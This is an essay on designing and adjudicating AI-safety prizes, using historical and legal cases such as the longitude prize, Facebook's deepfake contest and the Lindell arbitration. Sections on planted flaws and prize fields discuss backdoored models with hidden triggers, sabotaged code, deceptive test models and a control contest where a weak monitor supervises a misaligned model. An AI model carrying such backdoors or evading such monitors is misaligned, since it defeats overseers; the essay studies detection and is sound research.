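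Meta AI's figure of 65.18% is probably the typical probability that the winning detector gave to the correct label, not the share of videos it classified correctly. The winning log loss was 0.42798, and e^−0.42798 is 0.6518, which matches the reported accuracy to all four digits. A detector that was right about 85% of the videos, and always 85% confident, would have almost the same log loss. If the public figure comes from the same conversion, the best public log loss was about 0.19, less than half of the winning score on the hidden videos. Performance still got much worse on unfamiliar videos, but the winner may not have misclassified a third of them.

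#### The removal of the leading team

The team All Faces Are Real had led the preliminary standings on the hidden videos. Facebook removed it and the second-place team, saying both had used outside data that the rules did not allow. Both sides accepted the score, and the dispute was about how the team had built its detector.

Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020) gives both sides of the dispute. The rules let teams use outside data if it was free to all participants and the team had posted it to the contest forum before the deadline. The disqualified team, All Faces Are Real, had used a public collection of faces and images from YouTube videos licensed for commercial use. The team said Facebook and Kaggle accepted that it had met the rule on outside data but found that it had broken a separate rule on documenting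 winning entries. The companies had asked for written permission from the people who appeared in the data, which the team could not get because it could not identify them.

Facebook's concern was reasonable. It told the team that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights", and a licence from the person who uploads a video does not necessarily cover everyone who appears in it. Facebook had paid its own actors and got their agreement. Letting the winner use other people's faces without their consent would have been awkward for a company about to help release the winning code, and unfair to teams that had avoided such data because of the rules.

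However, Facebook and Kaggle had plenty of warning that entrants found the rules unclear. Seferbekov, who won after the disqualification, had asked how they would check outside data. Synced reports that another of his questions, about YouTube videos, went unanswered for three months. An answer before the deadline would have let every team replace doubtful data. Without one, entrants learned only after the scoring how strictly Facebook and Kaggle would apply the documentation rule. Harrison had made a similar complaint about the Commissioners' conditions. His case was stronger in one respect, because the documentation rule existed before the contest ended, even if entrants could not tell what it required.

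The team All Faces Are Real is seventh on Meta AI's final list, with a log loss of 0.445315. It must have held first place with a different score, because six others beat this one. Perhaps the organisers ranked another of the team's entries that did not use the disputed data, which would explain why some Kaggle users called the decision a "semi-disqualification".

The team discussed the decision with Facebook and Kaggle but had little chance of getting the money by going further. The rules limited a participant's claim in any dispute to out-of-pocket expenses of no more than $10. A court might not have enforced that limit, but the limit would probably have discouraged anyone from suing over a $500,000 prize. Gábor Fodor, an experienced Kaggle competitor, said the decision undermined trust in the contest, an effect that Khan's work on prizes would predict.

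### Planted flaws as reference answers

Facebook knew which of its own videos were fake because it had made them. Organisers of a safety contest can also know the answer in advance if they build a flaw into an AI model and ask entrants to find it. In the July 2026 post *AI safety prizes*, Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest of this kind run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They gave a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger. They published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and entrants had to work out the trigger.

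Such a puzzle is easy to judge because the organisers know the trigger and can test each answer by checking whether it produces the hidden behaviour. Outsiders can repeat the check because the weights are public. The organisers might still need to use judgment if an entrant found a different phrase that set off the same behaviour. They can avoid a dispute by announcing beforehand whether they will pay only for the original phrase or for any phrase that works.

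A correct answer shows that someone solved one puzzle, perhaps through lucky guesses or months of work on that model, but not that they have a method that would work on other models. The Commissioners had the same worry about H4. To test a method, organisers could run it on many models that the entrant had never seen. They would need to include some models without planted flaws, because a method that reports a flaw in every model would otherwise get a perfect score.

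AIMS's data bank includes two tests with planted answers. In Auditing Sabotage Bench, AI systems audit research code, some of which was sabotaged. For the Perturbation Benchmark, researchers inserted errors into papers and recorded which ones an AI reviewer found.

#### From planted flaws to natural ones

Such a test is meant to show how well a method detects errors that nobody planted. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones. If natural errors are just as easy to find, the 30 are 75% of the total, so there are 40 natural errors and 10 remain undetected. If they are only half as easy to find, there are 80 and 50 remain undetected. The test measures the detection rate for planted errors well, but it can't show which estimate is right.

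Natural flaws may well be harder to find than planted ones. Organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and a backdoor with one exact trigger is much more sharply defined than a general tendency to mislead users under pressure. The extra training that creates a planted flaw may also leave traces. A method could succeed by detecting those traces and then fail on a model that developed the same behaviour during ordinary training. The same doubt applies to the deceptive models in Poser, one of the SafeBench winners. Entrants in a puzzle like Jane Street's also know that there is something to find, so they can keep searching until they find it, while someone auditing an ordinary model has to decide when to stop.

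In Facebook's deepfake detection contest, detectors trained on the company's own fakes did much worse on hidden videos that included fakes from the internet. But the hidden set also contained new disguises, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the internet fakes. Separate scores for Facebook's fakes and those from the internet would have been more informative. After the contest, Facebook's academic partners also found ways to trick the winning detectors. A detector's score against a fixed set of fakes may therefore overstate how well it would do against someone trying to avoid it.

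A good check on a planted-flaw contest would use natural flaws already found in real models. Organisers could withhold these cases from contestants, run the leading methods on the affected versions, and see whether the highest-ranked methods still did best. The sample would be small and limited to flaws that somebody had noticed, but if the ranking held, funders would have much better reason to pay for success on planted flaws. Without such a check, a failure on planted flaws is more informative than a success, because a method that misses an obvious backdoor is unlikely to find a subtle one.

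### Which safety goals suit a prize

Delaney compares grants, which pay for research in advance, with prizes, which pay for results. A prize works best when the funder cannot predict who will succeed and can easily verify a solution. Prizes also suit funders who want publicity. The drawbacks include duplicated work, less sharing between rivals, and the exclusion of researchers who cannot afford to work without pay. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants or paying for partial results, which is roughly what the Commissioners did for Harrison before his sea trials.

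Funders also risk rewarding work that meets the winning conditions but misses the goal, if the conditions describe the goal poorly. A panel of experts can correct for this, but then entrants have a reason to please the panel. Delaney therefore sorts safety research largely by how precisely a funder could describe success.

| Field | A possible prize | Delaney's view |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how people use AI chips | A device that prevents a data centre from training models | Most promising |
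| AI control | A weak model that supervises a stronger, misaligned one | Between hardware and alignment |
| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | Finding a planted trigger | Suitable for some problems |
| Alignment | A very large award for a solution | Hard to specify |
| AI policy | None | Probably unsuitable |

The hardware example most resembles the longitude problem. A funder could ask for a device that lets existing data centres run AI models but not train new ones, with stated limits on its cost and quality. It could pay for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number of devices. A promise to buy addresses part of the Board's dispute with Harrison, because the maker has to supply many working copies to earn all the money. The funder would also need people to attack the devices, since a data centre's owner may want to get around them, and a device that meets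 every limit on cost and speed can still be easy to disable.

For AI control, Delaney imagines a contest in which the supervisor must flag malicious actions with a set minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. The rules would also have to limit false alarms, or a supervisor could win by flagging everything. The organisers would have made the misaligned model themselves, so a high score would leave the same doubt as with a planted backdoor about whether the supervisor would catch misbehaviour that arose naturally.

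Interpretability has puzzles with solutions that are easy to check, but Delaney warns that the field may change direction within a year and leave a prize tied to an outdated approach. The Inverse Scaling Prize had a similar problem when newer models reversed many of its winning trends. A short contest avoids much of this risk, although it gives people less time to develop something new.

Delaney also argues that philanthropists whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later, because the delay could more than double their money. A commenter on the post objects that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If both can double their money in a year, £1 million now is worth as much to a researcher as £2 million in a year, so the funder would have to offer twice as much for the same effort. The objection is correct about returns, but it doesn't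 affect Delaney's other reason for waiting, that advanced AI may later be able to help judge the work.

Delaney is pessimistic about writing detailed technical conditions for solving alignment, or even a narrow part of it. One alternative would be an award of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high confidence that the problem is solved. The reward would then depend on the future opinions of people who may disagree about what alignment means. Delaney thinks progress will probably come through many smaller improvements, and so doubts that one large prize at the end is the best approach.

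## How a dispute over a verified result would be settled

When a funder pays for a measured result, a claimant may still dispute the decision. Someone can settle a disagreement about arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but a disagreement about what the rules promised requires someone to interpret them, preferably someone who didn't write them. Harrison and the Commissioners argued about both at once, and the Commissioners ruled on most of it themselves.

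Most disputes over a verified result come down to one of these five questions.

| Question in dispute | Rule that would settle it | Who should apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the test valid? | A published list of faults that void a test, with objections due before anyone sees the results | A technical examiner accepted by both sides |
| Was the score computed correctly? | The claimant receives the calculation and the scoring code | Anyone can repeat it, and the examiner settles what remains |
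| Did the result reach the tier? | A formula, fixed beforehand, that allows for chance | The organisers, with no discretion |
| Were further conditions owed? | Only conditions published before entry count | An arbitrator or a court |
| Was the judge impartial? | Judges declare their interests, and the rules list grounds for removal | A body that neither pays nor judges |

The deadline for objections to the test matters because a claimant or funder who can wait for the result can object only if it goes against them. The Commissioners accepted the old figure for Jamaica's longitude before the ship sailed and objected to it afterwards. Some faults, such as a leak of the hidden test items, are discovered only later. The examiner should then decide whether the fault voids the test, if possible without knowing whose score would change.

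Errors of computation should be the easiest to settle. By refusing to give Harrison a copy of their computations, the Commissioners turned a dispute about arithmetic into one about honesty. A modern organiser has a better reason for secrecy, because detailed results can reveal hidden test items that later entrants will face. The examiner can repeat the calculation in private while the contest is open, and the organiser can release everything once it closes.

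Harrison objected to the further conditions imposed by the Act of 1765. The team that Facebook removed from first place in its deepfake contest had a similar but milder complaint, that a documentation rule was unclear. Mudge's family could take their accusations of bias against Maskelyne to Parliament, but few entrants in an AI contest could expect a legislature to hear their complaints.

### What American courts will review

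In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission offered $50,000 for the best way to block robocalls (automated sales calls). According to the Court of Federal Claims' *Frankel v. USA* (2015), half the marks were for whether a solution worked, a quarter for ease of use and a quarter for whether companies could roll it out. Nearly 800 people or companies entered. An administrator passed 268 entries to the three judges, who kept only the 115 or so that filtered calls. They gave numerical scores to seven finalists, and two shared the prize.

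David Frankel had proposed tracing calls back to their source, so his entry never received a score. He sued, arguing that the rules promised every entrant a judgment on the published criteria. Both sides accepted that his entry had formed a contract with the FTC, but he had also agreed that the judges' decisions were binding. The court followed earlier American cases, including *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878) and *Gillmore v. Procter & Gamble* (1969), and held that such decisions stand unless there is evidence of fraud, bad faith, gross mistake or irregularity. Frankel conceded that he had none, and he lost. Justia's *Frankel v. United States* (2016) reports that he lost again on appeal.

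The ruling makes sense for a contest that depends on opinion, since a court is unlikely to know more about robocalls than the judges do. It is less reassuring about added conditions, because the court treated the judges' use of an unpublished criterion to narrow the field as part of their discretion. A claimant with a measured result would probably be in a stronger position than Frankel. An error in adding up the score that changed the winner looks much more like a gross mistake than a preference for filtering does.

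The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for Humanity's Last Exam make the judges' decisions final and release the organisers from liability for damages of any kind, with no stated exceptions. An American court that followed these cases would still consider evidence of fraud or gross mistake, but not whether an entrant's question was better than the winning ones.

#### An arbitration award that did not last

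An entrant can do better if the rules provide for arbitration, though arbitration can also fail. In 2021 the businessman Michael Lindell claimed to have data showing that China had interfered in the 2020 US election. His company offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that the data did not come from the election. The company wrote the rules, chose the three judges and kept the right to resolve any ambiguity at its "sole discretion". Entrants had to prove their case to "a 100% degree of certainty".

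Robert Zeidman, a software developer, examined the files and submitted a report, which the judges rejected. He went to arbitration under the rules, and after a three-day hearing the arbitrators unanimously awarded him the $5 million. They reasoned that election data taken from the internet would consist of packet captures (recordings of network traffic), and that Zeidman had shown the files were not in that format.

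In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed the award. *Robert Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC* (2025) explains that Lindell's publicity had promised packet captures, but the official rules mentioned only information related to the election. The arbitrators had agreed that the rules were unambiguous, so under Minnesota law they could not interpret them using the publicity. The court found that the arbitrators had in effect added a new term. "Fair or not", the judges wrote, neither the arbitrators nor the court could change what the parties had agreed.

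Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify ‘Manifest Disregard’ as a Standard* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 12 January 2026. American courts still disagree about whether an arbitrator's disregard of the law is enough to overturn an award.

Zeidman had a neutral panel, which Harrison never had, but still didn't get the money because the contract was badly written. Entrants should check that the rules include any promise they rely on from a funder's announcement. Harrison's side had the same problem with the spoken assurance that Lord Sandwich supposedly gave before the second voyage.

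Reading the terms strictly can also protect claimants, because a court that won't let arbitrators add a term should be no more willing to let the funder add one after the test. A strict reading would not have helped Harrison in 1765, because Parliament had changed the terms by law. All these cases are American, so a court elsewhere might decide differently.

### Rules on who may judge

The FTC ran its contest under *Prize competitions*, a federal law in the U.S. Code. It bars judges from having a personal or financial interest in an entrant, working for one, or having family or financial ties to one. The agency offering the prize appoints the judges and must publish the basis for choosing a winner.

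Two other provisions address problems from earlier prizes. An agency can't announce a prize until it has the money or a written commitment for it, which reduces the risk that a winner will go unpaid, as Girard did in France. It also can't make entrants give up their right to sue if it misuses their trade secrets. Zachariah Williams feared roughly that kind of misuse.

The law's list of restrictions doesn't include ties between a judge and the paying agency. It also seems to allow a judge who favours a rival method. Maskelyne did not work for any claimant and had no known financial tie to one, so he could probably have judged Harrison's watch under this law. A good rule for AI prizes would also cover judges whose own research would gain or lose standing if the entry won. If applied too strictly, such a rule could exclude most people who understand the subject, as it would have in 1714. It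 may be enough for such judges to declare the interest and let someone else do the measuring.

The restrictions may also apply to too few people. HHS, the US health department, notes in its guidelines that judges under the law are the people who "select the winner or winners", so by that definition someone who only screens entries or runs the tests is not a judge. In the robocall contest, an administrator removed about two thirds of the entries before the judges saw any. Maskelyne had more influence through his readings of the watch at Greenwich than through his one vote on the Board. For a prize decided by measurement, the same conflict-of-interest rules should cover whoever chooses the test items, keeps the answers or runs the scoring code.

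### The vaccine committee

Gavi, a Geneva foundation that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, tried to separate payment from judgment more fully. With money from governments and other donors, it promised to buy new pneumococcal vaccines at a guaranteed initial price if they met a published standard. That standard, WHO's *Target Product Profile*, required among other things that a vaccine cover at least 60% of the samples from invasive disease in the target region and include three specified types of the bacterium.

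An Independent Assessment Committee decided whether a vaccine met the standard. Gavi's *Independent Assessment Committee Charter and Bylaws* (2011) gives it nine to eleven members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. A separate panel appoints them, deals with their conflicts of interest and can remove them. That panel includes people from Gavi, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two associations of vaccine makers. The makers therefore have a say in who judges them, while claimants had no say in who sat on the Board of Longitude.

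Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011) divides the decision into steps:

1. WHO assesses whether the vaccine is acceptable for United Nations agencies to buy. If it isn't, the application ends there.
2. WHO reports to the committee on how the vaccine meets one part of the standard.
3. The committee judges the other part and makes the final decision.
4. The committee's secretariat publishes the minutes, without confidential information.

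The committee can change an approved standard only if it finds that no manufacturer could meet it in time, and the new version can't be stricter. This rule would have prevented most of what Harrison complained about in 1765. It would have allowed Nesta to change the limit in its own Longitude Prize from 30 minutes to 60, if the committee had agreed that nobody could meet the shorter limit.

A manufacturer cannot appeal to any other body, but it can apply again at the next meeting or a later one. Reapplying largely replaces an appeal when the standard is fixed, because one company's second attempt does not affect another that has already qualified, but it would not work in a contest with a single winner.

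The arrangement is less protective than it first looks. Manufacturers have to accept that there is "no guarantee" of approval even if a vaccine meets the conditions, and the agreement they sign has a section headed "Unconditional and Express Waiver of all Claims". Gavi also chooses the staff who serve the committee, and the committee resolves disputes about its own responsibilities. It is therefore subject to about as little outside review as the Board of Longitude was in the eighteenth century, except that an outside panel can dismiss its members.

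The committee has not yet faced a serious dispute. Gavi lists four decisions, all unanimous approvals, covering two packagings of one vaccine from Pfizer and two of one from GlaxoSmithKline. In one case the committee met only a day after WHO had accepted the vaccine, so WHO had presumably already done most of the technical work. Independent judges also don't ensure that the incentive works, and a later evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the promise had accelerated research on new products.

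An AI prize could copy the appointing panel and the ban on stricter standards, and ask an outside laboratory to do the testing. It should leave out the clause that lets the committee reject an entry that meets the conditions.

### A worked example: 55 flaws out of 60

Suppose a funder offers a prize of £50,000 for a method that finds 80% of the flaws planted in AI models, £75,000 for 90% and £100,000 for 95%. The organisers plant 60 flaws and the best method finds 55, or 91.7%, which seems to qualify for £75,000.

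But the 60 flaws are only a sample. On another 60 of the same kind, the method might find 52 or 58. The Wilson interval, a standard way to describe this uncertainty, contains every true detection rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the count. If a method finds *x* flaws out of *n*, the 95% interval consists of the values of *p* for which

|*x*/*n* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the typical size of the chance variation when the true rate is *p*. For 55 out of 60, the interval runs from about 82% to 96%, so the method has very probably earned the first tier, but the other two are in doubt. If it had found 190 out of 200, the interval would run from about 91% to 97%, so only the third tier would be in doubt.

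The payment depends on which rule the funder has chosen.

| Rule | 55 of 60 | 190 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate (the point estimate) | £75,000 | £100,000 |
| Lower end of the interval | £50,000 | £75,000 |
| Retest if a higher tier is open | £50,000 now, perhaps more later | £75,000 now, perhaps more later |

A funder that chooses among these rules after seeing the result is in effect choosing how much to pay. Each rule is defensible if entrants know it beforehand, but the rules have different faults.

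Using the point estimate is simple and treats good and bad luck alike, but it often rewards methods whose true rate is below the threshold. A method with a true rate of 88% would find at least 54 out of 60, and so win the 90% tier, about 41% of the time.

The lower bound makes this much rarer. A method exactly on a boundary would pass only about 1% or 2% of the time. But the rule is harsh on good methods when the test is small. To reach each tier, a method would have to find at least this many flaws:

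| Tier | Point estimate, 60 flaws | Lower bound, 60 flaws | Point estimate, 200 flaws | Lower bound, 200 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 55 | 160 | 172 |
| 90% | 54 | 59 | 180 | 189 |
| 95% | 57 | Impossible | 190 | 197 |

With 60 flaws in the test, even a method that found all of them would not reach the top tier, because the lower bound for 60 out of 60 is 94%. The test would need at least 73 flaws for anyone to reach that tier. A funder who combined the lower-bound rule with a small test could therefore, in good faith, offer £100,000 that nobody could win. The 90% tier is possible to reach, but a method with a true rate of 93% would do so only 7% of the time with 60 flaws and 25% of the time with 200.

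A funder that wants to encourage work on a new problem could reasonably use the point estimate and accept some overpayment. If other people will rely on the certified rate for safety, the lower bound is the better rule, with a larger test or lower thresholds to offset its strictness.

The interval is also valid only if the flaws are independent. If the 60 flaws are ten versions each of six flaws, a method may find or miss all ten versions together, and the true uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives. The organisers should say how they will count near-copies before they run the test.

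#### What a retest can settle

Suppose the funder pays the £50,000 that isn't in doubt and plants 140 new flaws for a retest. The method finds 135 of them. Across both tests, it has found 190 out of 200, so the second tier is now secure and the claimant receives another £25,000.

The third tier is still open, and retesting could go on for a long time. A method that kept finding 97% of the flaws would have to be tested on about 460 flaws in total before its lower bound reached 95%. The rules therefore have to limit the number of retests and specify whether the lower bound or the point estimate applies after the last one. This claimant would end with £75,000 under the lower bound, or the full £100,000 under the point estimate, with exactly the required 190.

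The rules should also say whether a retest replaces the earlier result or adds to it. A claimant who can take two tests and keep the better score has an unfair advantage. The method with a true rate of 88% would have a 65% chance of winning the 90% tier by the point estimate, up from 41%. Combining the results removes most of this advantage. Checking the lower bound twice still gives a weak method a second chance to pass by luck, so the organisers should make the bound slightly stricter if they allow a retest.

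#### A limit on false alarms

The organisers also need to test each method on models with no planted flaws and limit how many of these it may flag.

Suppose the limit on false alarms is 5% and the method flags 4 of 100 clean models. The point estimate of 4% passes, but the interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. A funder that wanted the upper end of the interval to be below 5% could allow no false alarms in 100 clean models, or up to 11 in 400. Proving a low rate of false alarms can therefore take more test items than proving a high rate of detection.

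Even a 4% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. If one model in 100 has a flaw, a method that detects 92% of flaws and flags 4% of clean models would raise 488 alarms in 10,000 models, of which only 92 would be correct. The funder should set the limit with this kind of use in mind. Entrants must also use the same settings to measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate, since almost any detector can find more flaws if it is set to flag more models.

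A "clean" model may contain a natural flaw that nobody has noticed. If an entrant thinks that a result counted as a false alarm is a real flaw, the examiner should be able to look at the evidence and remove that model from everyone's score.

#### Who pays for the retest

If a result falls in the doubtful range, the funder should pay for a retest, because it chose the number of flaws and could have chosen more. It should also pay if the organisers made a mistake. If a claimant disputes a clear result, it is reasonable to require a deposit and return it if the claimant is right. If an entrant's own software crashes, the entrant should normally bear the cost.

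A deposit that covered the full cost would exclude some of the people prizes are meant to attract. Harrison offered security to borrow back his own watch, but a student with a good detector may have nothing to offer as security. A small fixed fee would discourage most idle complaints.

Organisers can avoid wasteful retests by retesting only the best methods. If they test 50 methods on 60 flaws each, then test the top five on another 140, they run 3,700 trials. Testing all 50 on 200 flaws would take 10,000. The organisers have to make 200 flaws either way, so the saving depends on how much each trial costs. They must also keep the other 140 flaws hidden until they are needed.

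### Corrections before the final score

Organisers won't foresee every problem in a new kind of test, and they can correct the rules much more fairly before anyone has earned the prize. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a semifinal that cut the field from 42 teams to seven, and a final a year later.

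The semifinal exposed two faults in the design. First, a system could earn points for fixing a flaw only if it had already proved by itself that the flaw existed. This disadvantaged systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them, so in the final the organisers tested each fix against the proofs found by all the teams. Second, teams had to do a great deal of work to adapt their systems to each software project, so the organisers switched to a common testing framework.

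DARPA also ran three unscored rounds before the final, on separate problems that resembled the scored ones. Teams could discover unclear rules or faults in their software there without losing anything. An unscored round would also have let Harrison and the Commissioners argue over how to find the watch's rate when no money depended on the answer.

The corrections came too late for the 35 teams already eliminated in the semifinal, which was unscored only in that its points did not carry over. Some of those teams may have been good at fixing flaws and would have done better under the new rule. If a practice round decides who can continue, the organisers should either correct the faults before it or let the affected teams back in.

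The final also penalized inaccurate submissions, which changed the ranking. A team that was right half the time on a problem lost 6% of its points for that problem, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the share of correct submissions. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the teams Theori and Trail of Bits had 227.0 and 220.0 points before penalties. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Because the penalty was part of the scoring design, nobody had to decide after the event how heavily to penalize Theori's inaccurate submissions.

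It was harder to say what the final had measured. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether a team's system kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused two leading systems to stall. A team could have argued that this made the test invalid, since it was supposed to measure skill with software flaws. The organisers could have replied that a system meant to work unattended has to manage its own disk space. Both positions are reasonable, so the rules for such a contest should state the largest project entrants can expect and whether a crash counts against them.

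### What appeals cost

Appeals can easily cost more than the prize. Frankel filed his complaint over $50,000 in August 2013 and lost his final appeal in 2016. Zeidman entered the Lindell contest in August 2021 and was still seeking payment more than four years later. Most AI benchmark prizes are far too small to justify a similar dispute.

The remedy matters as much as the hearing. Government Executive's *How the Government’s Quest to Block Robocalls Ended Up In Court* (2016) reports that the FTC's lawyers objected to the demand by Frankel, a losing entrant in the agency's robocall contest, for either the whole prize or a new contest. A new contest would have required judging hundreds of entries again because of one complaint. The Court of Federal Claims worried that a ruling for Frankel would encourage every losing entrant to sue.

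Those are good reasons to limit appeals, but not to rule them out. The FTC's lawyers also said that all three judges had evaluated Frankel's entry and none had thought it would work. According to the court, the judges excluded it because it wasn't a filter. Both may be true, but a score and two sentences of explanation for each of the 268 entries would have shown which reason was decisive. Writing these would have taken the judges some days, much less time than the three years of litigation.

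For a prize decided by measurement, an appeal could begin with a free recalculation, go to the technical examiner if the disagreement is about the test, and reach an arbitrator only if it is about the meaning of the rules. Short deadlines would keep appeals from delaying everyone. The funder should meanwhile pay whatever is not in dispute. If Harrison had received the reward for the voyage while the argument about copies continued, he would have been much less angry and could have worked on the next watch with less worry.

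Appeals cost more when prizes are awarded by rank, because one entrant's successful appeal pushes another down. A funder that keeps some money in reserve can correct a mistake without taking a prize back from someone who did nothing wrong.

### Discretion when entrants can game the score

A funder who follows a formula strictly may have to pay for something useless. For instance, the method in the worked example might meet every published condition but work only on planted flaws.

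*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a related problem in contests. Entrants in the model can raise their scores through original work, which depends on skill, or through routine work such as trying many settings, which AI makes easier. As AI improves, routine work becomes so productive that entrants do only that, and their scores no longer reflect skill.

They also used a language model to classify the techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle contests. Stronger contestants used about 50% more original techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of routine ones, and they scored roughly 4% higher, so scores did somewhat reflect skill. But the contests took place before ChatGPT, and AI systems can now do far more of the routine work and a good deal of the original work.

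Their result is only partly relevant to a safety prize, because a funder who needs a working detector shouldn't care whether its maker was clever or patient. But routine tuning to one kind of test is a further reason to doubt that a detector would work on natural flaws, and a formula based only on planted flaws can't account for that doubt.

One option is to let the judges refuse payment if an entry violates the spirit of the contest. This protects the funder well, but it gives the judges the same power the Commissioners had to raise new objections after an entry succeeds. Entrants would reasonably value the prize less, and those with unusual methods would have the most reason to fear being refused payment.

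It is usually better to limit discretion over whether to pay. The funder can list the kinds of gaming that disqualify an entry, such as reading leaked answers or detecting traces left by planting the flaws, and accept the burden of proving that they occurred. Judges can inspect the leading methods before they learn the scores, when they have less reason to look for an excuse not to pay. The funder can also keep a set of naturally occurring flaws hidden and announce in advance what share of the reward depends on it.

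If an entrant finds a form of gaming that isn't on the list, the funder should normally pay and change the rules for the next round. The entrant has shown that a safety test can be fooled, which the funder needed to know. The exception is deliberate deceit, which courts would probably treat as fraud anyway.

Letting judges pay more than the rules promise is much less dangerous than letting them pay less. The 1714 Act let the Commissioners pay extra for methods of "considerable Use", and a modern funder could set aside some money for a method that scores badly but contains a good idea. The judges would still have favourites, but they could not use that money to take away what someone else had earned.
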